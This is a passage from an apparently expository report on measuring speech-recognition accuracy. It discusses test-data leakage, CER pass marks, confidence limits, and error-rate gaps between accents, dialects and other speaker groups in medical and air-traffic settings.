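A recogniser can also benefit from training on other recordings in the same collection, even if no test clip has leaked. Keren and colleagues measured this by training models with one collection left out at a time:

| Test collection | CER, collection included in training | CER, collection left out |
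| --- | --- | --- |
| Multilingual LibriSpeech (audiobooks) | 3.27% | 4.3% |
| FLEURS (read sentences) | 11.95% | 20.95% |
| Common Voice (volunteers' recordings) | 19.57% | 33.46% |

Leaving out a collection also removes training speech in its languages, so part of the increase in error rate would occur with any loss of training data. But a hospital's own recordings are new to a recogniser, much as the left-out collection is, so the right-hand column is the better guide to the error rate the hospital should expect.

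Nahabwe and colleagues guarded against leakage inconsistently. They didn't test XLS-R or w2v-BERT on Kinyarwanda, because the developers of both had used the Common Voice recordings in that language for pre-training, an early stage that uses audio without transcripts. But they did test XLS-R on Luganda and Swahili, although its pre-training included 72 and 91 hours of Common Voice speech in those languages, respectively. If those hours included any test clips, they seem to have helped little, at least in Luganda, where XLS-R got half the words wrong.

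### Why leaked text favours language-model decoding

One leaked sentence can help the decoder a lot, as in this invented example. A doctor in a test recording says "forty milligrams of nadolol", a heart drug. The decoder uses a 4-gram model built from general text, in which "forty milligrams of" occurs only once, in a copy of the test sentence.

1. The word "nadolol" follows "forty milligrams of" every time the phrase occurs, so its probability before smoothing is 1. With the discount of 0.5 from the earlier example, it is still at least 0.5.
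2. Without the copied sentence, the phrase isn't in the text at all. The model falls back on shorter contexts and gives "nadolol" a probability of, say, 1 in 100,000.
3. The difference between the logarithms of these two probabilities is 10.8. With a language-model weight of 0.25, the leaked sentence adds 2.7 points to the score of the correct word.
4. That has the same effect as making the word about 15 times as probable on the acoustic evidence.

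The decoder could therefore get "nadolol" right in the test even if the audio strongly suggested another word. It would not have this help with the next patient's drug. Greedy decoding doesn't use the language model's text, so the leak doesn't change its error rate. The leak therefore exaggerates both the benefit of the language model and the accuracy of the finished system.

*Whisper-LM* (de Zuazo, Navas and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of this effect. The researchers trained Whisper further on Common Voice recordings and added 5-gram models in four languages. They tested it on other Common Voice recordings and on two outside collections per language, and checked how many test sentences also appeared in the 5-gram model's training text. The table gives the reduction in WER from adding the 5-gram model to Whisper large-v3, compared with beam search without it. A minus sign means WER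 rose.

| Language | Common Voice test sentences in the 5-gram text | Reduction, Common Voice | Reduction, outside collections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basque | 80% | 51% | 30% and 23% |
| Galician | 79% | 38% | 14% and −4% |
| Spanish | 77% | 18% | −1% and −10% |
| Catalan | 7% | 7% | 12% and 7% |

The overlap is so high because Common Voice volunteers often read sentences from Wikipedia, which is also a common source of text for language models. The Catalan organisers avoided this by collecting new sentences from authors, publishers and public bodies. The 5-gram model helped much more on Common Voice than on other test recordings in the three languages with high overlap, but not in Catalan.

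Another possible reason is that De Zuazo and colleagues tuned the language-model weight on Common Voice, which would favour that test. But they did the same in Catalan, where Common Voice had no advantage. The Catalan recogniser had trained on 1,643 hours of speech, against 26 for Basque, and may have had less to gain from a language model on familiar material. The Spanish recogniser, however, had trained on 435 hours and still shows the gap. Leakage is therefore the most likely explanation for much of the difference. Deleting the shared sentences from the text, rebuilding the 5-gram models and decoding again would test this directly.

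De Zuazo and colleagues conclude that the gains on outside collections are real, because nearly all of those collections had an overlap of 1% or less. That seems right, and these are the gains that matter to a new user. In Spanish, a user who expected the 18% reduction measured on Common Voice would have got slightly worse transcripts on both outside collections.

Some overlap between the test sentences and the language model's training text is legitimate. Doctors often dictate phrases such as "no acute distress", and a language model that has learned them will help transcribe future notes too. The test is misleading only when its sentences overlap with the training text more than future speech will.

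### A CER of 10% as a pass mark

Omnilingual ASR covers more than 1,600 languages, too many for anyone to inspect the transcripts in each one. Keren and colleagues therefore count the languages in which it has a CER of 10% or less, a measure they call "very coarse". Their largest model met this threshold in 1,237 of 1,570 languages, or 78%, with an average CER of 7.1%.

The overall share hides a sharp divide between languages with more and less transcribed speech for training. The following figures are for a slightly larger set of languages:

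| Training speech | Languages | CER below 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 50 hours | 249 | 236 (95%) |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | 841 (95%) |
| Less than 10 hours | 546 | 195 (36%) |

In the last group, the average CER was 18.0%. The CTC version of the system did almost as well, with 184 languages below the mark (34%) and an average of 18.6%.

The results also depend heavily on what people were saying in the test recordings. For most of the languages, the main source was MMS-lab, a collection of mostly religious readings with good sound and only a few speakers per language. Keren and colleagues acknowledge that this collection largely determines their results by language. A group of 83 languages labelled for the Amazon basin had an average CER of 2.0%, while 209 Indo-European languages, the family that includes English, Spanish and Hindi, averaged 9.1%. This is probably because the Amazonian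 recordings were nearly all clear readings of religious texts, while the Indo-European ones also included harder material. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the system transcribes everyday speech better in Amazonian languages.

Keren and colleagues report results by collection for a smaller CTC model. Its CER was 3.3% on audiobooks, 6.1% on MMS-lab and 9.4% on FLEURS, but 16.4% on Common Voice, 25.4% on Babel, which includes telephone conversations, and 26.1% on spontaneous speech recorded for the project. The model therefore passes on three of the six collections. They warn against comparing results from different collections directly because recording conditions, speakers and subject matter vary. The collections also cover different languages. Even so, languages that pass because they were tested on religious readings might well fail on conversation.

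The choice of test recordings also affected how Keren and colleagues built the system. One way of mixing the training data gave the lowest CER in every language group, and 4.5% on MMS-lab. Another gave 6.1% on MMS-lab but did better on Babel (25.4% instead of 27.6%) and Common Voice. They chose the second mix for the final models because they wanted a system that could handle varied recordings. If they had considered only the number of languages with a CER below 10%, they would probably have chosen the first.

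Even on suitable recordings, a transcript with a CER below 10% can be unusable. The greedy Dhivehi transcripts described earlier had a CER of 6.19%, yet two words in five were wrong. The 10% threshold is reasonable for deciding which languages need more training data, but it is far too lenient for deciding where a nurse can rely on the text.

### What an error-free test can prove

Counting dangerous errors directly is better for assessing safety, but the size of the test limits what it can prove. The 3/n rule for dictated doses also applies to whole utterances. If a recogniser makes no dangerous errors in 300 independent utterances, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true rate of such errors is about 1%. In a control tower with 1,000 transmissions a day, a 1% rate would mean ten dangerous errors daily.

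A single dangerous error in 300 utterances would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. The relevant part of many test sets is much smaller than 300 utterances. Even with no dangerous errors, the limit would be 4.4% for the 66 telephone clips in the Malaysian benchmark and 11% for the 25 clips per language in Zolkepli's main test. Neither test was designed to certify safety, and Zolkepli describes the CER of a single language as a rough number.

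The limit also applies only to the mixture of speech in the test. Suppose 15 of the 300 utterances are from emergencies and the rest are routine. The overall limit is 1%, but the limit for emergencies is 18%, because only 15 utterances provide evidence about them. Utterances that were also in the training data provide little evidence about new speech. If 100 of the 300 were in the training data, the limit based on the remaining 200 would be 1.5%.

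### What to report about a test set

A hospital or aviation authority can judge whether a published CER applies to its own work only if the report describes the test recordings. The report should state:

- who was speaking, to whom and about what, and whether they were reading, dictating or talking freely
- the microphone or radio channel, and the level and type of background noise
- the number of utterances, speakers and hours, with a separate CER for each kind of speech
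- which collections the developers used for training and for tuning the decoder, and whether the test comes from any of them
- how many test recordings and sentences also occur in the training audio or the language model's text, and the CER without them
- how many doses, callsigns or other critical items the test contains, how many were wrong, and the upper limit on the error rate

Buyers often can't check for overlap because many companies don't publish their training data. The simplest solution is to record new sentences after the recogniser's release. Keeping an old test private is less reliable. De Zuazo and colleagues included a private Basque collection as a check on leakage because its sentences were supposedly unavailable online, but they found 13% of them in the 5-gram model's training text.

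## How differences between speakers change the reported rate

Even when the test recordings are of the right kind and nothing has leaked, the average CER can mislead, because recognisers transcribe some people far better than others. Suppose 20 nurses dictate the same amount of text, and the CER is 3% for 18 of them and 30% for the other two. The average is (18 × 3 + 2 × 30) / 20 = 5.7%, which is nearly twice the rate for the 18 nurses and less than a fifth of the rate for the other two.

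If a hospital tries the software on only five of the 20 nurses, chosen at random, there is a 55% chance that it will miss those two and measure a CER of 3%.

Wormald and Harrington (2026), in *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition*, found a similar spread among 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester, the same speakers that Harrington and colleagues studied. Each man talked freely for about five minutes in a quiet room. The recogniser was CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper designed to transcribe hesitations. The average WER was 9.88%. Nine of the men were between 6% and 8.5%, but individual rates ranged from 3.06% to 32.39%. The true rates may be slightly higher, because the researchers made the reference transcripts by correcting CrisperWhisper's output, and seeing a transcript can influence what a checker hears.

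No single feature of the men's speech predicted the errors. The man with the highest WER, whom the researchers call Matthew, spoke fast, but the man with the lowest WER spoke almost as fast and articulated much more clearly. Another man hesitated more often than Matthew, but mostly by saying "uh" or "um", and CrisperWhisper transcribed 93% of those correctly. Matthew tended to repeat words or break off mid-word, which the recogniser transcribed much less accurately. All 13 men belong to the same broad demographic group, so even an error rate for "young British men" would have been little help in predicting Matthew's.

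### Audits by accent and dialect

Most audits compare groups of speakers, and nearly all of them report WER. The best-known, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 black and 42 white Americans. The recordings were matched by the speaker's age and sex and by length. The average WER was 35% for black speakers and 19% for white speakers. WER exceeded 50% in 23% of the recordings of black speakers, compared with 1.6% of those of white speakers.

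Error rates also varied widely among the black speakers. Their median WER was 38% in Princeville, a rural town in North Carolina, but 20% in Rochester, New York, where the speakers used fewer features of African American English. The white speakers all came from two sites in California, where the medians were 18% and 15%. Because all the black speakers came from the East, region may account for part of the gap between the two groups.

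Koenecke and colleagues also tested whether the acoustic model or the language model caused the gap. The companies' language models were secret, so the researchers used public ones instead, including GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. GPT-2 predicted the black speakers' words slightly better on average, with a perplexity of 45 against 55. They then compared error rates on 206 short phrases that both black and white speakers had said, such as "and my mother was a". Averaged over the five recognisers, the WER was about 19% for black speakers and 10% for white speakers. The words were identical, so the difference must come from how people said them.

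This is good evidence that pronunciation alone can produce a large gap. The paper calls the gap on identical phrases equally large. The ratio was about two to one in both tests, but the difference fell from 16 points to 10. The test also doesn't rule out harm from the language model on other phrases, because phrases that both groups used are unlikely to contain dialect grammar. "He a pastor" was much harder for GPT-2 to predict than "he's a pastor", with perplexities of 305 and 67.

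Current recognisers make fewer errors, but the gap remains. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine open models on about 26,500 recordings of Americans who all read the same prompts. Black speakers had the highest WER of seven ethnic groups with every model. These are four of the nine:

| Recogniser | WER, white speakers | WER, black speakers | Lowest WER of any group | Highest divided by lowest |
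| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wav2vec 2.0 (CTC, no language model) | 26.3% | 41.6% | 26.3% | 1.6 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 3.3% | 3.1 |
| Granite Speech 8B (LLM decoder) | 7.6% | 12.1% | 5.3% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B (LLM decoder) | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.8% | 3.0 |

Wav2vec 2.0 is the fairest of the four systems by the ratio in the last column, but only because its error rate is high for every group. Qwen3-ASR has nearly twice that ratio, yet it would make a fifth as many errors for black speakers. Ginjala and colleagues therefore recommend publishing each group's error rate as well as a relative measure.

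A recogniser can improve on average while getting worse for one group. On Common Voice, the overall WER fell from 12.6% with Whisper medium to 11.0% with the larger Whisper large-v3, but on the 511 recordings of Indian-accented speech it rose from 13.2% to 19.0%. About half of the larger model's errors on those recordings were insertions, many of them from repetition loops, so a small share of the recordings may account for much of the rise.

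Noise can also widen the gap between accents. With moderate noise added, Qwen3-ASR's WER rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents but fell slightly for Canadian accents. A test in a quiet office could therefore miss much of the disadvantage a doctor with an Indian accent would have in a busy ward.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether gaps between accents have narrowed as developers train larger models on more speech. They ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight test sets. For each set, they subtracted the WER for a standard accent from the WER for the accent with the highest average. The mean gap ranged from 9 points, between Irish and southern British English, to 26 points, between Vietnamese-accented and mainstream American English. It shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. But several of the systems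 were designed mainly to cover more languages or more tasks, so the result doesn't rule out that individual developers have made their English recognisers fairer.

Some systems seem to have small gaps between accents. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) reports WERs between 5.8% and 9.1% across all accents for two LLMs that take audio as input. But the voices were synthetic and may lack the broken-off words and slurred sounds that made Matthew's speech so hard to transcribe.

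### Age, sex and speech impairment

The evidence on age is less consistent. Ginjala and colleagues compared four age groups and found that speakers aged 46 to 65 had the highest WER with Whisper large-v3, at 11.4%. With Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, the same group had the lowest WER on the same recordings, at 2.8%, so middle-aged voices are not inherently hard to transcribe.

Findings on differences between men and women also vary. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) tested recognisers that transcribe speech sounds instead of words, and found similar error rates for both sexes in three collections. Ginjala and colleagues found almost no difference on Common Voice, but on the prompted recordings Qwen3-ASR 1.7B had a WER of 6.8% for men and 3.1% for women.

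The disadvantage is better established for people with speech or cognitive impairments, though the samples are often small. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) cites lower accuracy for people with dysarthria, Down syndrome and Parkinson's disease. In one study it describes, the WER was 15 to 34% for healthy older adults, depending on the task, and 23 to 34% for people with memory complaints, mild cognitive impairment or dementia. Both ranges reach 34%, so a healthy speaker may fare no better on the hardest task. But these patients are less likely to notice and correct errors in their own records.

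### Pilots and controllers

In air traffic control, recognisers transcribe pilots less accurately than controllers. The best system in the Airbus competition had a WER of 10.5% for pilots and 5.5% for controllers, according to Pellegrini and colleagues. Its F1 score for call signs was 79.0% for pilots and 86.8% for controllers. A read-back monitor needs both sides of the exchange, so an average over the two overstates its accuracy on the pilot's half.

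Pellegrini and colleagues suggest that pilots' accents were more varied, whereas most of the controllers were French and French-accented English was the most common kind in the training data. Overlap between the speakers in the training and test sets may also have contributed. The organisers shuffled the utterances before dividing them into the two sets, and a controller, who talks all day on the same frequency, is more likely than a passing pilot to appear in both.

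In the same results, the WER was 5.5% for women and 8.2% for men, but 78% of the women's utterances came from controllers, so much of the gap is probably due to job rather than sex.

Controllers' accents matter as well. Wee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications*, trained Whisper models on radio traffic with Southeast Asian accents for the Singapore air force. They compared them with models that other developers had trained on a different collection of radio traffic, called ATCO2:

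| Model | WER, Southeast Asian traffic | WER, ATCO2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper small, trained on Southeast Asian traffic | 9.8% | 57.4% |
| Whisper small, trained on ATCO2 | 70.4% | 42.5% |
| Whisper large-v3, trained on ATCO2 | 55.3% | 37.6% |

If an airport in Singapore bought a recogniser because of its European results, it could perform much worse than expected. The table overstates the effect of accent, however, because the two collections also differ in place names, local phrases and radio noise, and the ATCO2 models had about two hours of training speech, compared with 37 hours for the Southeast Asian models.

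### Whether a language model narrows the gaps

A language model could help speakers with unfamiliar accents most, because the acoustic model makes more errors on their speech. For example, many people drop the last consonant of "test", especially before another consonant. A greedy decoder may then output "blood tes", but a language model can restore "blood test" because the phrase is common.

A language model could also do the opposite, by penalising grammar that is rare in its training text. In African American English, speakers can leave out "is" or "are", as in "she tired". Suppose that the acoustic log-probability is −2 for "she tired" and −3 for "she's tired", and that the language model gives them −15 and −10. Greedy decoding outputs "she tired", which is what the speaker said. With a language-model weight of 0.25, the scores are −5.75 and −5.5, so the decoder outputs "she's tired".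 This change is harmless, but others can alter the meaning. Earlier research found that "be comin'", which describes something that happens regularly, can turn into "became". An error like that in a medical history could turn a recurring symptom into a single event. Names that are rare in the training text are at a similar disadvantage.

The clearest paired measurement comes from *Improving Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, which compares greedy decoding with a 4-gram model for 24 speakers, four for each of six first languages:

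| First language | WER, greedy | WER, 4-gram | Fall in points | Fall in percent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vietnamese | 23.30% | 17.01% | 6.3 | 27% |
| Mandarin | 14.85% | 9.76% | 5.1 | 34% |
| Arabic | 10.95% | 7.53% | 3.4 | 31% |
| Spanish | 10.48% | 7.04% | 3.4 | 33% |
| Korean | 8.18% | 4.75% | 3.4 | 42% |
| Hindi | 6.93% | 4.43% | 2.5 | 36% |

With the language model, the gap between Vietnamese and Hindi speakers fell from 16.4 points to 12.6, but the ratio of their error rates rose from 3.4 to 3.8. The difference in points matters more to someone correcting the transcripts, and by that measure the language model helped the Vietnamese speakers most. But all the speakers read prepared sentences in standard English, so the experiment couldn't detect any penalty for dialect grammar.

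In *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2025) used spontaneous speech from interviews with 68 people in Washington, DC. They looked at words in which speakers often drop a final consonant or say "-in" for "-ing". Adding a 5-gram language model to wav2vec 2.0 cut errors on these words by 35%, from 12,734 to 8,283. Reduced pronunciations raised the WER by an estimated 2.1 points without the language model, and still raised it by an estimated 3.0 points with it. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.6, so the difference between them may well be due to chance.

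The language model therefore reduced errors for these speakers a good deal, but it did not remove the extra errors caused by their pronunciation. Its training text included transcripts of the tested interviews, which gave it an unusual advantage. News or clinical notes would contain less of the dialect, so a model trained on them might help less.

Grammar seems to affect the error rate separately from pronunciation. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026), the same researchers tested five recognisers on 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers. Leaving out "is" or "are" raised the WER of the whole utterance more than dropping a final consonant did. Dropping a consonant mainly affected the word itself. Larger or better-trained versions of a model had a lower WER overall but didn't consistently reduce either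 effect.

This is compatible with the earlier finding that the acoustic model caused most of the racial gap. In the recordings that Koenecke and colleagues analysed by hand, pronunciation features were seven times as common as grammatical features, so a grammatical feature such as a missing "is" can cause more errors each time it occurs and still account for fewer errors in total.

Ginjala and colleagues found no sign that LLM decoders widen racial gaps, but they acknowledge that they compared different models trained on different data. No one has yet run a paired experiment that decodes the same dialect speech with and without a language model, keeps the test interviews out of that model's training text, and reports both CER and WER for each speaker. Until someone does, a hospital should compare the two decodings on speech from its own staff and patients.

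### Counting speakers as well as clips

A tester learns more from two clips of different people than from two clips of the same person. If a recogniser makes many errors in one clip because of the speaker's accent, it will probably make many in that speaker's next clip. Statisticians measure how similar a speaker's clips are by the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in error rate between clips that comes from differences between speakers. It is 0 if speakers don't differ and 1 if each speaker's clips all have the same error rate.

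With m clips from each speaker, the variance of the average is larger than for independent clips by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of clips by this factor gives the number of independent clips that would carry the same information. For 25 clips from five speakers and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 25 clips are worth about 11. The table gives other cases with the same ρ:

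| Speakers | Clips per speaker | Total clips | Equivalent independent clips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 11 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 15 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 45 |

Quadrupling the recordings from the same five people adds very little information about the error rate. If the correlation between error rates on clips from the same speaker is 0.3, any number of clips from five people gives at most as much information as about 17 clips (5 / 0.3) from different speakers. Recruiting 15 more people is a far better use of the effort.

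The correction also weakens the evidence from an error-free test. With no dangerous errors in 300 independent messages, the upper limit on the error rate is 1%. If the messages come from ten pilots, 30 each, and ρ is only 0.1, the design effect is 3.9. The 300 messages then provide as much information as about 77 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 4%.

In practice, testers can avoid estimating ρ by resampling speakers, as Zolkepli did within each language. A simple version works like this:

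1. Draw speakers at random from the test until there are as many as in the original. The same person can come up more than once, and some won't come up at all.
2. Take all the clips of each speaker drawn, counting them twice if the speaker came up twice, and calculate the CER.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

To compare greedy and language-model decoding, the tester uses the same draw of speakers for both and records the difference in error rate each time. Resampling individual clips instead would treat them as independent and usually make the interval too narrow. Resampling speakers can't make up for having too few of them. Five speakers allow only 126 different draws, and each draw includes only people the testers recorded.

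Zolkepli's 1,250 clips came from 514 speakers, or about 2.4 clips each. If ρ were 0.3, the 25 clips in a typical language would give about as much information as 17 clips from different speakers, which is another reason to treat the CER of a single language as a rough figure.

### Speakers in both training and test

A recogniser can learn the voices in its training data as well as the sentences, so testing it on the same speakers tends to underestimate its error rate for new ones. *Improving Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* measures the effect. Before any training on non-native speech, the recogniser had a WER of 12.47%. Training on sentences outside the test set from all 24 speakers lowered it to 9.27%. When the researchers left out six speakers at a time and tested on those six, the WER averaged 9.96%. The improvement was therefore 3.2 points for familiar speakers but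 2.5 for new ones. Part of the difference comes from training on a quarter fewer speakers.

The penalty was larger for recognisers trained on a single accent. Their WER averaged 7.4% when the training data included all four speakers of the accent, and 8.9% on a speaker left out of it. Error rates also varied widely between left-out speakers, even those with the same accent.

Test speakers can't always be kept out of the training data. In five of Zolkepli's 50 languages, the same speakers appear in both sets because the collection has no others. Wee and colleagues describe how they divided their recordings but don't mention separating the speakers, so the error rate for a controller who is new to the system may be higher than the 9.8% they report.

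Training and test speakers can legitimately overlap when the system will serve the same people. If a recogniser is adapted to a clinic's six doctors, the clinic should test it on new recordings of those doctors. But the clinic's patients change every day, as do the pilots who radio a control tower, so a recogniser for either group should be tested on voices it was not trained on.

### Reporting the worst-served speakers

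The simplest way to correct a misleading average CER is to publish beside it the CER of the speaker group with the highest rate. Metzger and colleagues compare systems this way, but developers rarely do. Of the 61 benchmark evaluations in the technical reports for their 16 systems, only 12 accounted for accent.

The worst group's measured rate tends to be higher than its true rate, because chance affects which group comes last. If a recogniser served 22 accents equally well, the highest measured rate would be about two standard errors above the true one. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 26 points, but it could easily explain a gap of two or three points between small groups. Testers can avoid this bias by using half of the speakers to identify the worst group and the other half to measure its error rate.

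A group's error rate can also hide an individual's, as Matthew's case shows, so a report should include a high percentile of the speakers' own error rates. The choice of percentile matters because, among the 20 nurses, the 90th percentile is 3% (the 18th-lowest rate) and the 95th is 30% (the 19th-lowest). With so few speakers, it is better to publish every rate, without names.

A hospital could also set a limit, such as a CER of 5%, and count the speakers who exceed it. The 3/n rule then applies to people instead of doses. If none of 60 randomly chosen speakers exceeds the limit, the hospital can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of its users do. With 13 speakers, as in Wormald and Harrington's study, one user in five could still exceed the limit even if nobody in the sample did.
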